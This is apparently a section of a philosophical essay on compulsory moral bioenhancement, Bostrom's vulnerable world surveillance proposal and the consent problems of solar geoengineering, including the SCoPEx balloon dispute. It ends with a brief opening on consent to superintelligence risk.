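Savulescu later wrote that moral enhancement might be mandatory if humanity's existence were threatened and the loss of freedom were very narrow, such as losing the ability to kill large numbers of innocent people while remaining free in every other respect. He considers this an easy rescue and judges it by the same four-factor test he applied to COVID-19 vaccines.

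Proportionality is the hardest part of that test because a relative view lets a large enough benefit to others justify any burden on one person, while an absolute view limits that burden however large the benefit. Under the relative view, which Savulescu attributes to Peter Singer, someone might have to give away 70 per cent of their income to save people in a poor country.

The choice seldom matters for vaccines, but it could matter greatly for moral enhancement. Imagine a treatment for all eight billion people that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction but leaves one person in 10,000 permanently unable to love anyone. On average, it would save eight million lives and leave 800,000 people with this harm. A relative view would probably allow the treatment. An absolute view gives different answers depending on when one measures the cost, because each person faces only a small risk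 beforehand, but afterwards 800,000 people have lost something that perhaps nobody has the right to take from them.

Measuring the harm afterwards would rule out almost every compulsory vaccine, because a vaccine given to enough people will occasionally disable or kill someone. It is more sensible to limit the risk each person faces beforehand, which still gives some protection. If doctors knew the treatment would harm everyone with a certain gene, those people would face far more than a 1 in 10,000 risk, and the government could not compel them to take it.

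A limit set relative to the benefit rules out nothing if the benefit is infinite. Crutchfield (2018), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, comes close to this position. Crutchfield holds that the cost of failing to prevent "ultimate harm", meaning human extinction or a world so bad that life is not worth living, is "indefinitely high", so no burden from an intervention could outweigh preventing it. But Crutchfield also thinks a 0.1 per cent chance of ultimate harm would be too small to justify a programme. If the cost were unlimited, any chance above zero would be enough. The judgement about the 0.1 per cent chance is more reasonable, and it means that side effects and lost freedom still count.

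### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It acts only when someone is about to decide on a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the idea. People can still commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft or tax evasion.

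Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, do not expect anyone to build the God Machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. Strictly speaking, it would not be a moral enhancement, because it would leave people's motives unchanged and remove their ability to act on the worst ones. They use the case to ask what could be wrong with a perfectly effective restriction that affects only terrible acts.

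Persson and Savulescu think most people would lose very little. A woman who stays in a room because she likes it there stays freely, even if someone has locked the door without her knowledge. Similarly, they argue, a man who decides against murder for his own reasons deserves as much credit as he would have without the machine, since it did nothing to him. The machine takes away the freedom of a would-be murderer, but they think sparing the victim matters far more. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, David DeGrazia defends a similar trade-off because he thinks moral behaviour is very important however free it is.

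Harris asked who would regulate or review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest a democratically elected assembly, which could add borderline acts to the list of forbidden acts or remove them. Killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented would always be forbidden, and certain other acts would always be allowed. The machine would intervene if the assembly was about to change either of these fixed lists. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing out that Hitler came to power through elections.

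The limit would guard against a future Hitler, but whoever wrote the first list would have a power that later voters could not take back. They would also have to settle questions that deeply divide societies, such as abortion, which many people regard as killing an innocent human being and many others regard as a woman's right. Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, call the device a "police machine" and argue that it would interfere with freedom of thought even if an elected government controlled it.

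Persson and Savulescu also compare the machine to the Christian God, who is supposed to know everyone's thoughts without anyone complaining about privacy. The comparison is weak because a faction could seize control of the machine, which believers do not think is possible with God.

### The freedom to do wrong

Harris bases his main objection on a line from *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who cannot do wrong do not choose to do good, so there is no virtue in it. He says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came. He can make that choice for himself, but other people would also die because of it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, adds that Harris's side has yet to explain why the freedom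 to do wrong should be worth more than people behaving well. That is especially hard to explain for mass murder, which nobody has a right to commit.

The objection applies more strongly to the God Machine than to a drug that increases sympathy, because a kind person can still do wrong. Persson and Savulescu believe that women generally have a greater capacity for sympathy than men, and they note that nobody considers women less free.

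However, this reply weakens their original argument. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes a treatment that ensures better conduct from one that only makes people more motivated to be moral. If the treatment only increases motivation, people remain free to do wrong, and some of the 800 dangerous people might still attack. A treatment that ensures better conduct would stop them, but only by removing the freedom that Harris wants to protect. The argument from catastrophe therefore supports compulsion only if the treatment is almost guaranteed to prevent attacks.

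Harris also doubts that a drug could weaken only bad feelings. A drug that dulled aggression might also dull justified anger, and someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured a friend would be morally worse for it. He prefers education and cognitive enhancement, partly because prejudices such as racism usually involve false beliefs that people can correct. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that traditional moral education is probably not enough when humans already have the means to wipe out life on Earth.

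### Voluntary enhancement, and enhancement that backfires

The ethicist Vojin Rakić takes a middle position. He argues, against Harris, that greater intelligence would not be enough because people often know what is right and fail to do it. Unlike Persson and Savulescu, he thinks moral enhancement should be voluntary. Rakić and Ćirković consider freedom essential to being human, so in their view a state that imposed enhancement would already be doing some of the harm it was trying to prevent. They warn against a "survival at any cost" bias, the assumption that nothing matters more than the survival of the species.

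This argument is persuasive if survival requires a permanent tyranny, but less so if people lose only the wish to commit mass murder. A voluntary programme would also miss the people Crutchfield says we should worry about, those with no interest in becoming better.

Voluntary enhancement could still help with slower dangers. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes deliberately destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from dangers that persist because people are unwilling to change their behaviour, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* links the slower dangers to people's tendency to care much more about the near future and those close to them than about distant strangers. If half the population volunteered for a treatment that made them more willing to cut their emissions, emissions would fall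 even if the other half did nothing. Compulsion is therefore least necessary for the problems that moral enhancement would be most likely to help solve.

Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that moral bioenhancement could reduce the threat from certain kinds of malicious people while significantly increasing the threat from others. For example, someone who believes that life contains more suffering than happiness might want to end all life out of compassion, and stronger sympathy could make that person more determined. A stronger sense of justice could do the same to a terrorist avenging a massacre.

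Torres concludes that moral enhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public. But if it makes even a few people more dangerous, compulsion ensures that they all receive it. To prevent this, doctors would first need to identify those people, and if they could do that, the government could deal with them directly and leave everyone else alone.

### Crutchfield's case for secrecy

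Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. Doctors might give it to children during routine vaccinations without telling the parents or recording it in the child's health record, and the doctors might not know they were giving it. A programme could also deliver it through the public water supply or the ventilation systems of public buildings.

To defend this, Crutchfield treats enhancement as a public health measure and compares a secret programme with an open one:

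- A secret programme would reach more people, because nobody could refuse.
- It would restrict liberty less, since the government would have no refusers to fine or imprison.
- It would be fairer, because rich people could not simply pay the penalty.
- It might even respect autonomy better, because people who knew that a drug had changed their values would find it harder to accept those values as their own.

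Crutchfield concedes that an open programme does better on transparency and perhaps on solidarity and trust, but considers these less important.

The point about liberty is mistaken. Suppose a surgeon secretly gives blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who has refused it. The surgeon uses no force, and the patient will not be upset if she never finds out. But the surgeon has overridden her refusal more completely than an open court order would have, because she could have contested the order. A secret programme needs no penalties for refusal only because nobody can refuse it. The point about autonomy is similarly flawed, since people can feel that their values are their own even when somebody else chose them.

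Secrecy also conflicts with publicity, the requirement that a government be able to explain a policy openly to the people it binds. Publicity allows some secrets. Police forces use unmarked cars, for example, but voters know that they do and can change the rules. A secret enhancement programme would fail if voters knew it existed, because people would avoid the vaccines or the water. One of the public health frameworks that Crutchfield draws on requires public justification for any infringement of liberty, but Crutchfield treats openness as one of several values, which the others can outweigh.

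Nobody could hold the programme to account either, because people cannot challenge a programme they do not know about. Austria suspended its COVID-19 vaccine mandate after an expert commission reviewed it, and an unvaccinated man was able to challenge the mandate in court. Secrecy would also make injuries harder to trace. Doctors found rare side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines partly because they knew who had been vaccinated. If a secret treatment injured one in 10,000 of 100 million children, doctors would see 10,000 injured children, but the medical records would not show that they had all received the treatment.

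If the secret came out, people would trust vaccines much less, and even a small fall in measles vaccination can let outbreaks spread.

Crutchfield adds that the programme need not be public policy and that someone other than a government could run it. That would let any group convinced of its own good judgement drug a city's water. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, points out that the people designing and running a moral enhancement programme would have the moral flaws that supposedly make it necessary. Crutchfield suggests that the administrators could take the treatment too, which might strengthen their motivation to keep the programme secret. It could just as well make them feel obliged to reveal it.

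Crutchfield accepts that a reader who finds covert enhancement unacceptable may conclude from the same argument that compulsory enhancement is unacceptable too. But an open programme with penalties would avoid the problems of secrecy, so rejecting covert enhancement does not settle whether an open programme could be justified.

### Does any such treatment exist?

No drug or device comes close to what Persson and Savulescu's argument requires. The best-known experiments involve serotonin and oxytocin, two chemicals that affect mood and social behaviour.

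In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin. The volunteers became less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, and they rejected fewer unfair offers in a bargaining game. In an experiment published in 2015, people on citalopram gave up about 73 pence to spare a stranger one electric shock, compared with 44 pence for people on a placebo.

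Greater reluctance to hurt a stranger looks like a moral improvement, but the other results are harder to judge. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether it is right to harm one person to save five, and someone who accepts every unfair offer lets people profit from treating others unfairly. Evidence from outside the laboratory is also less encouraging. Yasmina Molero and colleagues (2015) studied Swedes who took antidepressants of the same type and found that, among those aged 15 to 24, the rate of convictions for violent crime was 43 per cent higher while they were on the drugs than while the same people were off them. Their illness may explain this better than the drug does, but the result gives no reason to expect that such drugs would make a population more peaceful.

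Oxytocin at first seemed promising for moral enhancement. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) had people play a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Of the 29 people who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. But when Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 people, they found no overall effect on trust. Even a reliable effect would have uncertain moral value, because trusting people are easier to deceive or recruit.

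Brain stimulation also has mixed effects. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it is likely to change only particular capacities, and not always in the desired direction. Greater empathy, for example, may make people kinder to members of their own group but harsher in retaliating against outsiders. Sparrow points out in *Better living through chemistry* that alcohol and ecstasy would also count as moral enhancers under the kind of definition Savulescu and Persson use. He expects that if a technology could shape behaviour effectively, people would be much more likely to use it for ill than for good.

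The best evidence that a drug can improve people's conduct concerns medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients and found that the crime rate was 32 per cent lower among men and 41 per cent lower among women during periods when they took their medication. The study measured real crimes rather than choices in a laboratory game. However, the drugs treat a diagnosed condition and probably work by making people less impulsive. They might therefore help someone planning a biological attack, which requires patience and concentration.

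Researchers would find it extremely hard to show that any treatment stops the rarest and most dangerous people. If such people are one in ten million, a trial with 100,000 participants would have only a 1 per cent chance of including one. Researchers could measure traits such as aggression or generosity instead, but they would have to guess whether improving these would also prevent mass murder. A government therefore could not show beforehand that the treatment met Savulescu's requirement of effectiveness.

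### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If nobody can reliably improve people's motives, a government might try to stop them from acting on bad ones. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

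Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for the present situation, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out an attack, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

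Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance would help with some much more than others:

| Type | How it arises | Example | Value of watching individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | High, if the police can act in time |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Unclear, and possibly harmful |
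| 2b | Many people gain from acts that are each slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than it is | Often low, since polluters can be penalised later |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Very low, since nobody intends harm |

Bostrom expects changing people's motives to do little against the first type. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It could be one, a hundred or ten thousand. Cutting the number of potential attackers from 800 to 400 would prevent devastation only if the number required lies between 400 and 800, a small part of that range.

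Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he ironically calls a "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors.

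Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, this comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

The figure leaves out false accusations. If the system wrongly identified one harmless person in 100,000 as a serious threat, it would accuse about 80,000 innocent people, or a hundred for each dangerous person it caught, even if it caught all 800. Bostrom expects that if nuclear weapons were easy to make and a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about how frightened people would react, but their support would not amount to consent from the innocent people in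 prison.

### Abuse and timing

The system could also be used to oppress people. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Rakić and Ćirković think a future totalitarian state could last much longer than earlier ones because it would have better technology for watching and controlling people. A mistake in setting up such a system might then be permanent.

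A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, and a black ball might give only days or hours of warning, so Bostrom discusses building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. As a safeguard, the system could require permission from several independent bodies before it operated, and show each official only the information they legitimately needed. This would help against a single corrupt official, but much less against a government that controlled all the bodies.

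The consent of whole countries is also a problem. Bostrom argues that if one biological attack could kill billions, the world could not let any state refuse to monitor its citizens, even one whose constitution guaranteed their privacy. For his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose the system on everyone else in an emergency. Nearly everyone agrees that people should not destroy cities, but that does not mean they consent to wear a camera or to let a foreign government decide who wears one.

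Bostrom does not say that the benefits of surveillance outweigh these dangers. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general ability to deal with black balls would require. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea.

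### Changing motives or watching conduct

Nobody can yet say whether compulsory moral enhancement or universal surveillance is the less restrictive alternative, because they would not work equally well. No effective moral enhancement exists, whereas Bostrom thinks surveillance with existing technology could deal with a considerable share of the first type of threat.

Both measures also have less coercive alternatives. Bostrom suggests background checks for people who work in certain laboratories, tighter controls on who can buy dangerous biological supplies, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. These alternatives burden thousands of people instead of billions. They would not work against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, but nobody has discovered one. Until someone does, or there is strong evidence that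 someone will, universal measures of either kind fail the test.

If targeted controls were no longer enough, choosing between surveillance tags and compulsory enhancement would be harder. A tag would affect every hour of a person's life, while an enhancement might take one injection and leave a harmless person feeling much the same. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, argues that people may be entitled to strong protection against having their minds read but only weak protection against having them influenced. Advertisements, background noise and the wording of a question all influence people's thoughts, so a strong right against influence would forbid much of ordinary life. This would favour enhancement over a mind-reading machine, but Bostrom's tags would record what people do and say, not what they think. Crutchfield also allows that a right to bodily integrity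 could protect people from some interventions, and a compulsory drug would be an obvious candidate.

A government could also let people choose between enhancement and surveillance. In the example with 99 per cent uptake, only the 80 million people who refused enhancement would wear tags. At $140 each, the tags would cost about $11 billion a year. A dangerous person would have to accept either the treatment or the monitoring. The policy would still be coercive, and even if every dangerous person had refused enhancement, 99,999 of every 100,000 people wearing tags would be harmless. It would also fail if the treatment was unreliable, because a plotter could take it, remain dangerous, and avoid being watched. But it would give conscientious objectors an alternative to having their character altered.

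Universal surveillance matters as an alternative to compulsory moral enhancement because it is easier to reverse. A government can collect the tags and delete the recordings, though a bad government would not want to. People who have worn a tag for ten years can still judge by their own values whether it was worth it, whereas people whose motives have been changed would judge the change with their new motives. Their approval would not show that they would have consented beforehand, because the treatment might have produced it.

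## Solar geoengineering and the limits of collective consent

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. A few countries could do it with aircraft, and everyone on Earth would live with the results. It raises a problem of consent and risk imposition rather than coercion because, unlike a surveillance tag that a government makes everyone wear, it requires nothing from the people it affects.

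### How it would cool the planet

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine particles about 20 kilometres up, above the rain that would wash them out. Winds would spread them around the world, and they would reflect perhaps 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), past eruptions and climate models both indicate that a large programme could begin to lower average temperatures within months.

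The effects would differ by region because blocking sunlight does not exactly reverse what greenhouse gases do. The gases trap heat day and night in every season, but particles can reflect sunlight only where the sun is shining, so they do little in a polar winter. Less sunlight also means less evaporation, so less rain would fall on average. Lazard reports that for some regions, some models project more rainfall and others less. Clark (2023) points out that the technology would not recreate a world without climate change or stop the oceans from becoming more acidic.

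Nobody could opt out, because a country that voted against the programme would be under the same particles as one that voted for it.

Stopping suddenly could also be dangerous, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a war interrupted a programme that had been offsetting one degree of warming, most of that degree could return within about ten years, roughly four times as fast as the planet is warming now. Farmers would have little time to adapt to this rapid warming, which climate scientists call termination shock.

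People who changed their minds about geoengineering could not stop it abruptly, as a patient can usually stop medical treatment. They would have to reduce it slowly, over decades, while removing carbon from the air. Wong (2014) argues in *Maintenance Required* that ethicists have tended to overlook this need for upkeep after a programme begins. People born later would inherit the work without having agreed to it.

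### Hansson's case against group consent

In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent is the wrong model for decisions that affect whole groups, such as where to put a chemical plant.

One problem with collective consent is that nobody can say precisely who is affected. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but the effects of a factory fade gradually with distance, so any boundary is partly arbitrary. Solar geoengineering needs no such boundary among living people because it affects them all, but it also affects people who have not been born and cannot consent.

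Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which would block every large project. Suppose only one person in a million would refuse a plan. A village of 1,000 people would have a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing unanimously, but a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000 refusers, any one of whom could stop the plan, however many lives it would save.

A community could avoid the veto by voting, but the vote would also bind the people who lose it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes Hansson's objection that such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson therefore would not call it informed consent.

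Hansson's main objection to using informed consent for collective decisions was that it asks people only to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should also help decide what the options are. A referendum on cooling the planet by one degree would not let voters choose to cool it by less, cut emissions faster or spend the money on sea walls.

Asveld (2006) concludes in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that consent to a technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to a medical treatment, but should give each individual less power to decide. Patients and doctors usually share the aim of protecting the patient's health, so the consent procedure can concentrate on preventing deception and coercion. But people often disagree about the aim of a new technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, thought the masts served only luxury.

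Hansson's argument about vetoes is a decisive reason not to require everyone's agreement. His point about opting out is more limited, because elections also bind the losers, and that does not make them worthless. But a government that had won a referendum on geoengineering would be misleading people if it claimed the same permission that a surgeon gets from a patient.

### Varelius and Grill on how much each person's refusal should count

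The philosopher Jukka Varelius defended collective informed consent against the objection about vetoes by arguing that individual vetoes are sometimes appropriate in group decisions. Where they are not, he argued, each person's power over the decision should depend on what they have at stake. For instance, a landowner should not be able to veto the use of land that means nothing to him if other people need it to survive.

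On this view, a farmer who depends on the monsoon should have more say over geoengineering than a city dweller who dislikes a whiter sky. That seems right, but it does not settle the hardest conflicts. If a plan would save one region from deadly heat and dry out the fields of another, lives are at stake in both. The people affected cannot all have a veto, because some would want to block the plan and others its rejection. Someone would also have to measure the stakes before the vote, but climate models cannot yet predict which regions would lose rain.

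Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, asks when a divided group can be treated as if it had consented, and compares two imaginary barracks. In Sparta, 81 per cent of the warriors mildly welcome a ban on loitering in the courtyard, while the other 19 per cent would lose the afternoons that make their lives bearable. In Athens, 81 per cent badly want a new courtyard, while 19 per cent object on principle but would lose almost nothing. The vote is the same in both, but only the Athenians can plausibly be said to have consented as a group. Group consent therefore depends on how much each side would gain or lose, as well as on the number of people in favour.

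Grill also doubts that altruistic consent should count in full. If people in cool countries vote for geoengineering only because they think it would help people in hot ones, they are consenting on other people's behalf. However many people voted this way, their votes would not amount to permission from people in the hot countries who refuse.

However, the more a rule relies on costs and benefits, the less it relies on consent. Grill shows that if the rule counts everyone's net gains and losses equally, it becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and agreement matters only insofar as it affects them. To remain a rule about consent, the rule has to give some weight to a refusal even when the refuser would benefit.

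### Wong's three models of consent

Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, applies three models of consent to the climate:

- Explicit consent means that people actually agree. Nobody could ask everyone, let alone future generations, and it is unclear how agreement could be voluntary when there is no way to opt out.
- Implied consent is inferred from how people behave in a similar situation. If they accept a certain risk from flying, for example, they might be said to accept the same risk from geoengineering. But nobody knows the probabilities for geoengineering, and people may accept a risk as customers that they would reject as citizens. Experts would also end up deciding what everyone else had agreed to.
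- Hypothetical consent is the easiest to apply because nobody has to be asked, which is also its weakness. People disagree deeply about what a good society is, so they would also disagree about the conditions under which to imagine everyone agreeing.

Wong leaves open the possibility of consent to geoengineering. Critics often argue that geoengineering is illegitimate because people could not decide on it directly, but this assumes that only explicit consent counts. That assumption is natural for people who think citizens should take part in every major decision, but supporters of representative democracy may think it is enough for people to accept the institution that decides. Wong discusses a proposal of this kind by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in which a decision is legitimate if it comes from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral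 rights.

The best case for collective consent is that everyone has to share one climate but people want different ones, so some will not get the climate they want. If each person had a veto, one person could decide for everyone else. A fair procedure at least respects the losers as much as the winners. It would have to consider alternatives to geoengineering, protect every population's food and water, compensate those who lose, review the decision regularly, and include a plan for ending geoengineering gradually.

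This standard is reasonable, but "authorisation" describes it better than "consent", because some people would still have refused. No existing institution meets it. Many governments that would negotiate for their citizens have never won a free election, and nobody represents future generations.

### The SCoPEx balloon

Researchers at Harvard University faced some of these problems with a much smaller project, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. They wanted to release a small amount of particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. C2G's *An important opportunity to engage with SAI research governance* quotes the project's statement that it was "not a test of solar geoengineering per se", since it would not have cooled anything measurably.

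The team first planned a flight to test the balloon's equipment. It was to launch in June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, part of the homeland of the indigenous Saami people. According to the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory that ran the project, this flight would have carried neither particles nor the equipment to release them. The group estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights took place in 2019. It chose Sweden partly because the pandemic had made a launch in the United States impractical.

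On 24 February 2021, the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups asked for the flight to be cancelled. Their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), complained that, as far as they knew, the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish government. Harvard had appointed an advisory committee to oversee the project, but almost all its members were American citizens or residents and none represented Sweden.

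The letter's signatories also rejected the technology itself, citing termination shock and the danger that governments would cut emissions more slowly. They argued that the flight could not be separated from the project's overall purpose, and wrote that such research "must not be advanced in the absence of full, global consensus on its acceptability".

The Swedish Space Corporation promised in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight would go ahead only if it was legal and "ethically appropriate". On 31 March the advisory committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until the public there, including indigenous people, had been consulted. The company cancelled the flight the same day, according to AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021).

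The SCoPEx team told its advisory committee in late 2023 that it intended to suspend the project, and Harvard announced the cancellation in March 2024, before any flight had taken place. In its closing statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that any future flight follow thorough engagement with local communities and that the researchers set clear criteria for a launch.

### Did a harmless test need consent?

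The flight would have been no more dangerous to people on the ground than the hundreds of other research balloons launched each year without the consent of everyone below. If this one needed consent, it must have been because of its purpose.

According to the Saami Council's letter, the Harvard researchers had argued that no single project should have to settle whether deploying geoengineering would be ethical, or who should decide, because such a requirement would halt research. The Council replied that the technology carries such extraordinary risks that those questions have to come first.

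Wong describes two ways research might lead to deployment. Scientists and funders may acquire an interest in seeing the technology used, and institutions set up to study it may build momentum. Both are plausible, but SCoPEx is evidence that the momentum can be stopped, since a letter and a committee were enough to ground its balloon. A test can also make deployment less likely, for example if researchers find that the particles damage the ozone layer.

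It therefore makes sense to distinguish consent to research from consent to deployment. Consent to an early experiment should come from the people near it, and it should not count as consent to anything larger. A community with a veto over flights from its own area cannot block all research, because the scientists can go elsewhere. But letting every community veto research anywhere would recreate the problem Hansson identified, and the demand for full global consensus comes close to giving them that power.

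The distinction between testing and deployment becomes less useful as experiments grow. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that scientists could measure a programme's effect on regional rainfall only by running it at a large scale for years. Such a test would already be a deployment, and the whole world would have to authorise it.

Local consent also has drawbacks. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar work continues in less visible settings. If researchers are stopped only when they consult people, others will learn to keep their work quiet.

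Starting an experiment before consulting the public can backfire. In 2024 the council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected a small outdoor experiment that had begun before residents were asked to approve it. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), someone at the meeting complained that the researchers had gone "to great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny" until the project was already running.

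Some supporters of research think that opponents demand consultation in bad faith. *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (Legal Planet, 2021) makes this charge in its title. The Saami Council complained that nobody had consulted it, but it also held that no such test was acceptable anywhere, so consultation would probably not have changed its mind. But people who are consulted are entitled to say no. The committee had asked for engagement without saying whether a refusal would have stopped the flight. It later recommended setting criteria for a launch in advance, which would have made that clear.

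In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), ten former members of the Harvard committee argue for standardised or centralised oversight of research. UC Santa Cruz reports that their experience showed that governing experiments case by case is inadequate. A committee appointed by one university was poorly placed to decide what the Saami, or anyone else outside Harvard, had to be asked.

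### The risk of forbidding research

Forbidding research could also harm people who have not consented. In Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the climate scientist Ken Caldeira says that solar geoengineering may one day be needed urgently. If a heatwave killed a million people, a frightened government might start a programme even if no one had studied it properly, and a ban on research would have made that programme more dangerous without preventing it.

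The people most exposed to heat are often poor and live in countries that have emitted little carbon dioxide. They did not agree to global warming, and nobody has asked them whether a possible remedy should go unstudied. Frank Keutsch, who led SCoPEx, said the research had support among people from more climate-vulnerable countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Solar geoengineering Not in our skies say Indigenous groups*. That support is a reason to involve those countries, but it does not show that the rest of their people consent.

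The Saami are in a similar position. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023) counts indigenous peoples among those most vulnerable both to climate change and to any environmental effects of geoengineering. A decision either way could therefore harm them.

Critics reply that research diverts money and attention from cutting emissions. The research would take relatively little money. The US National Academies proposed spending $100 million to $200 million over five years, whereas Clark estimates that a worldwide move to renewable energy would cost trillions of dollars a year. The loss of attention could matter much more, because a government that expects a cheap way to cool the planet may feel less pressure to close its coal plants.

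The danger of ignorance is a good argument against banning all research, but it does not justify every experiment. Researchers can learn much from computer models, laboratory work and past volcanic eruptions. If they want to fly a balloon over people who object, they should be able to explain what they would learn from the flight that they could not learn from these other methods, and why they cannot fly it somewhere else.

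### Ventures, bans and talks by late 2026

Private companies have gone ahead without an international agreement. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the authorities. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. A company that earns money only if governments deploy its product has a clearer vested interest than a university laboratory.

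Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. These laws are a form of collective refusal by elected legislatures, but they apply only to releases within each state. If another country started a programme, its particles would still drift over Florida. A ban can stop a state's own scientists from studying the technology while leaving its residents exposed to releases elsewhere.

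International rules on solar geoengineering are weak. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity said that, apart from small scientific studies, no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. Campaigners quoted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight* call this a de facto moratorium, but it is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

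In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. According to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), the field remains deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of such research.

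The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players, such as a small country or a billionaire, are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. That leaves more time to negotiate than if solar geoengineering were so cheap and easy that one of them could act before anyone else had a say. But the decision would probably fall to a few powerful states, and nobody could easily stop them from acting without the consent of the rest.

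## Building superintelligence without asking those at risk

Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and the heads of some of them have said it could kill everyone. Critics complain that these companies are putting billions of people at risk of death without their permission.

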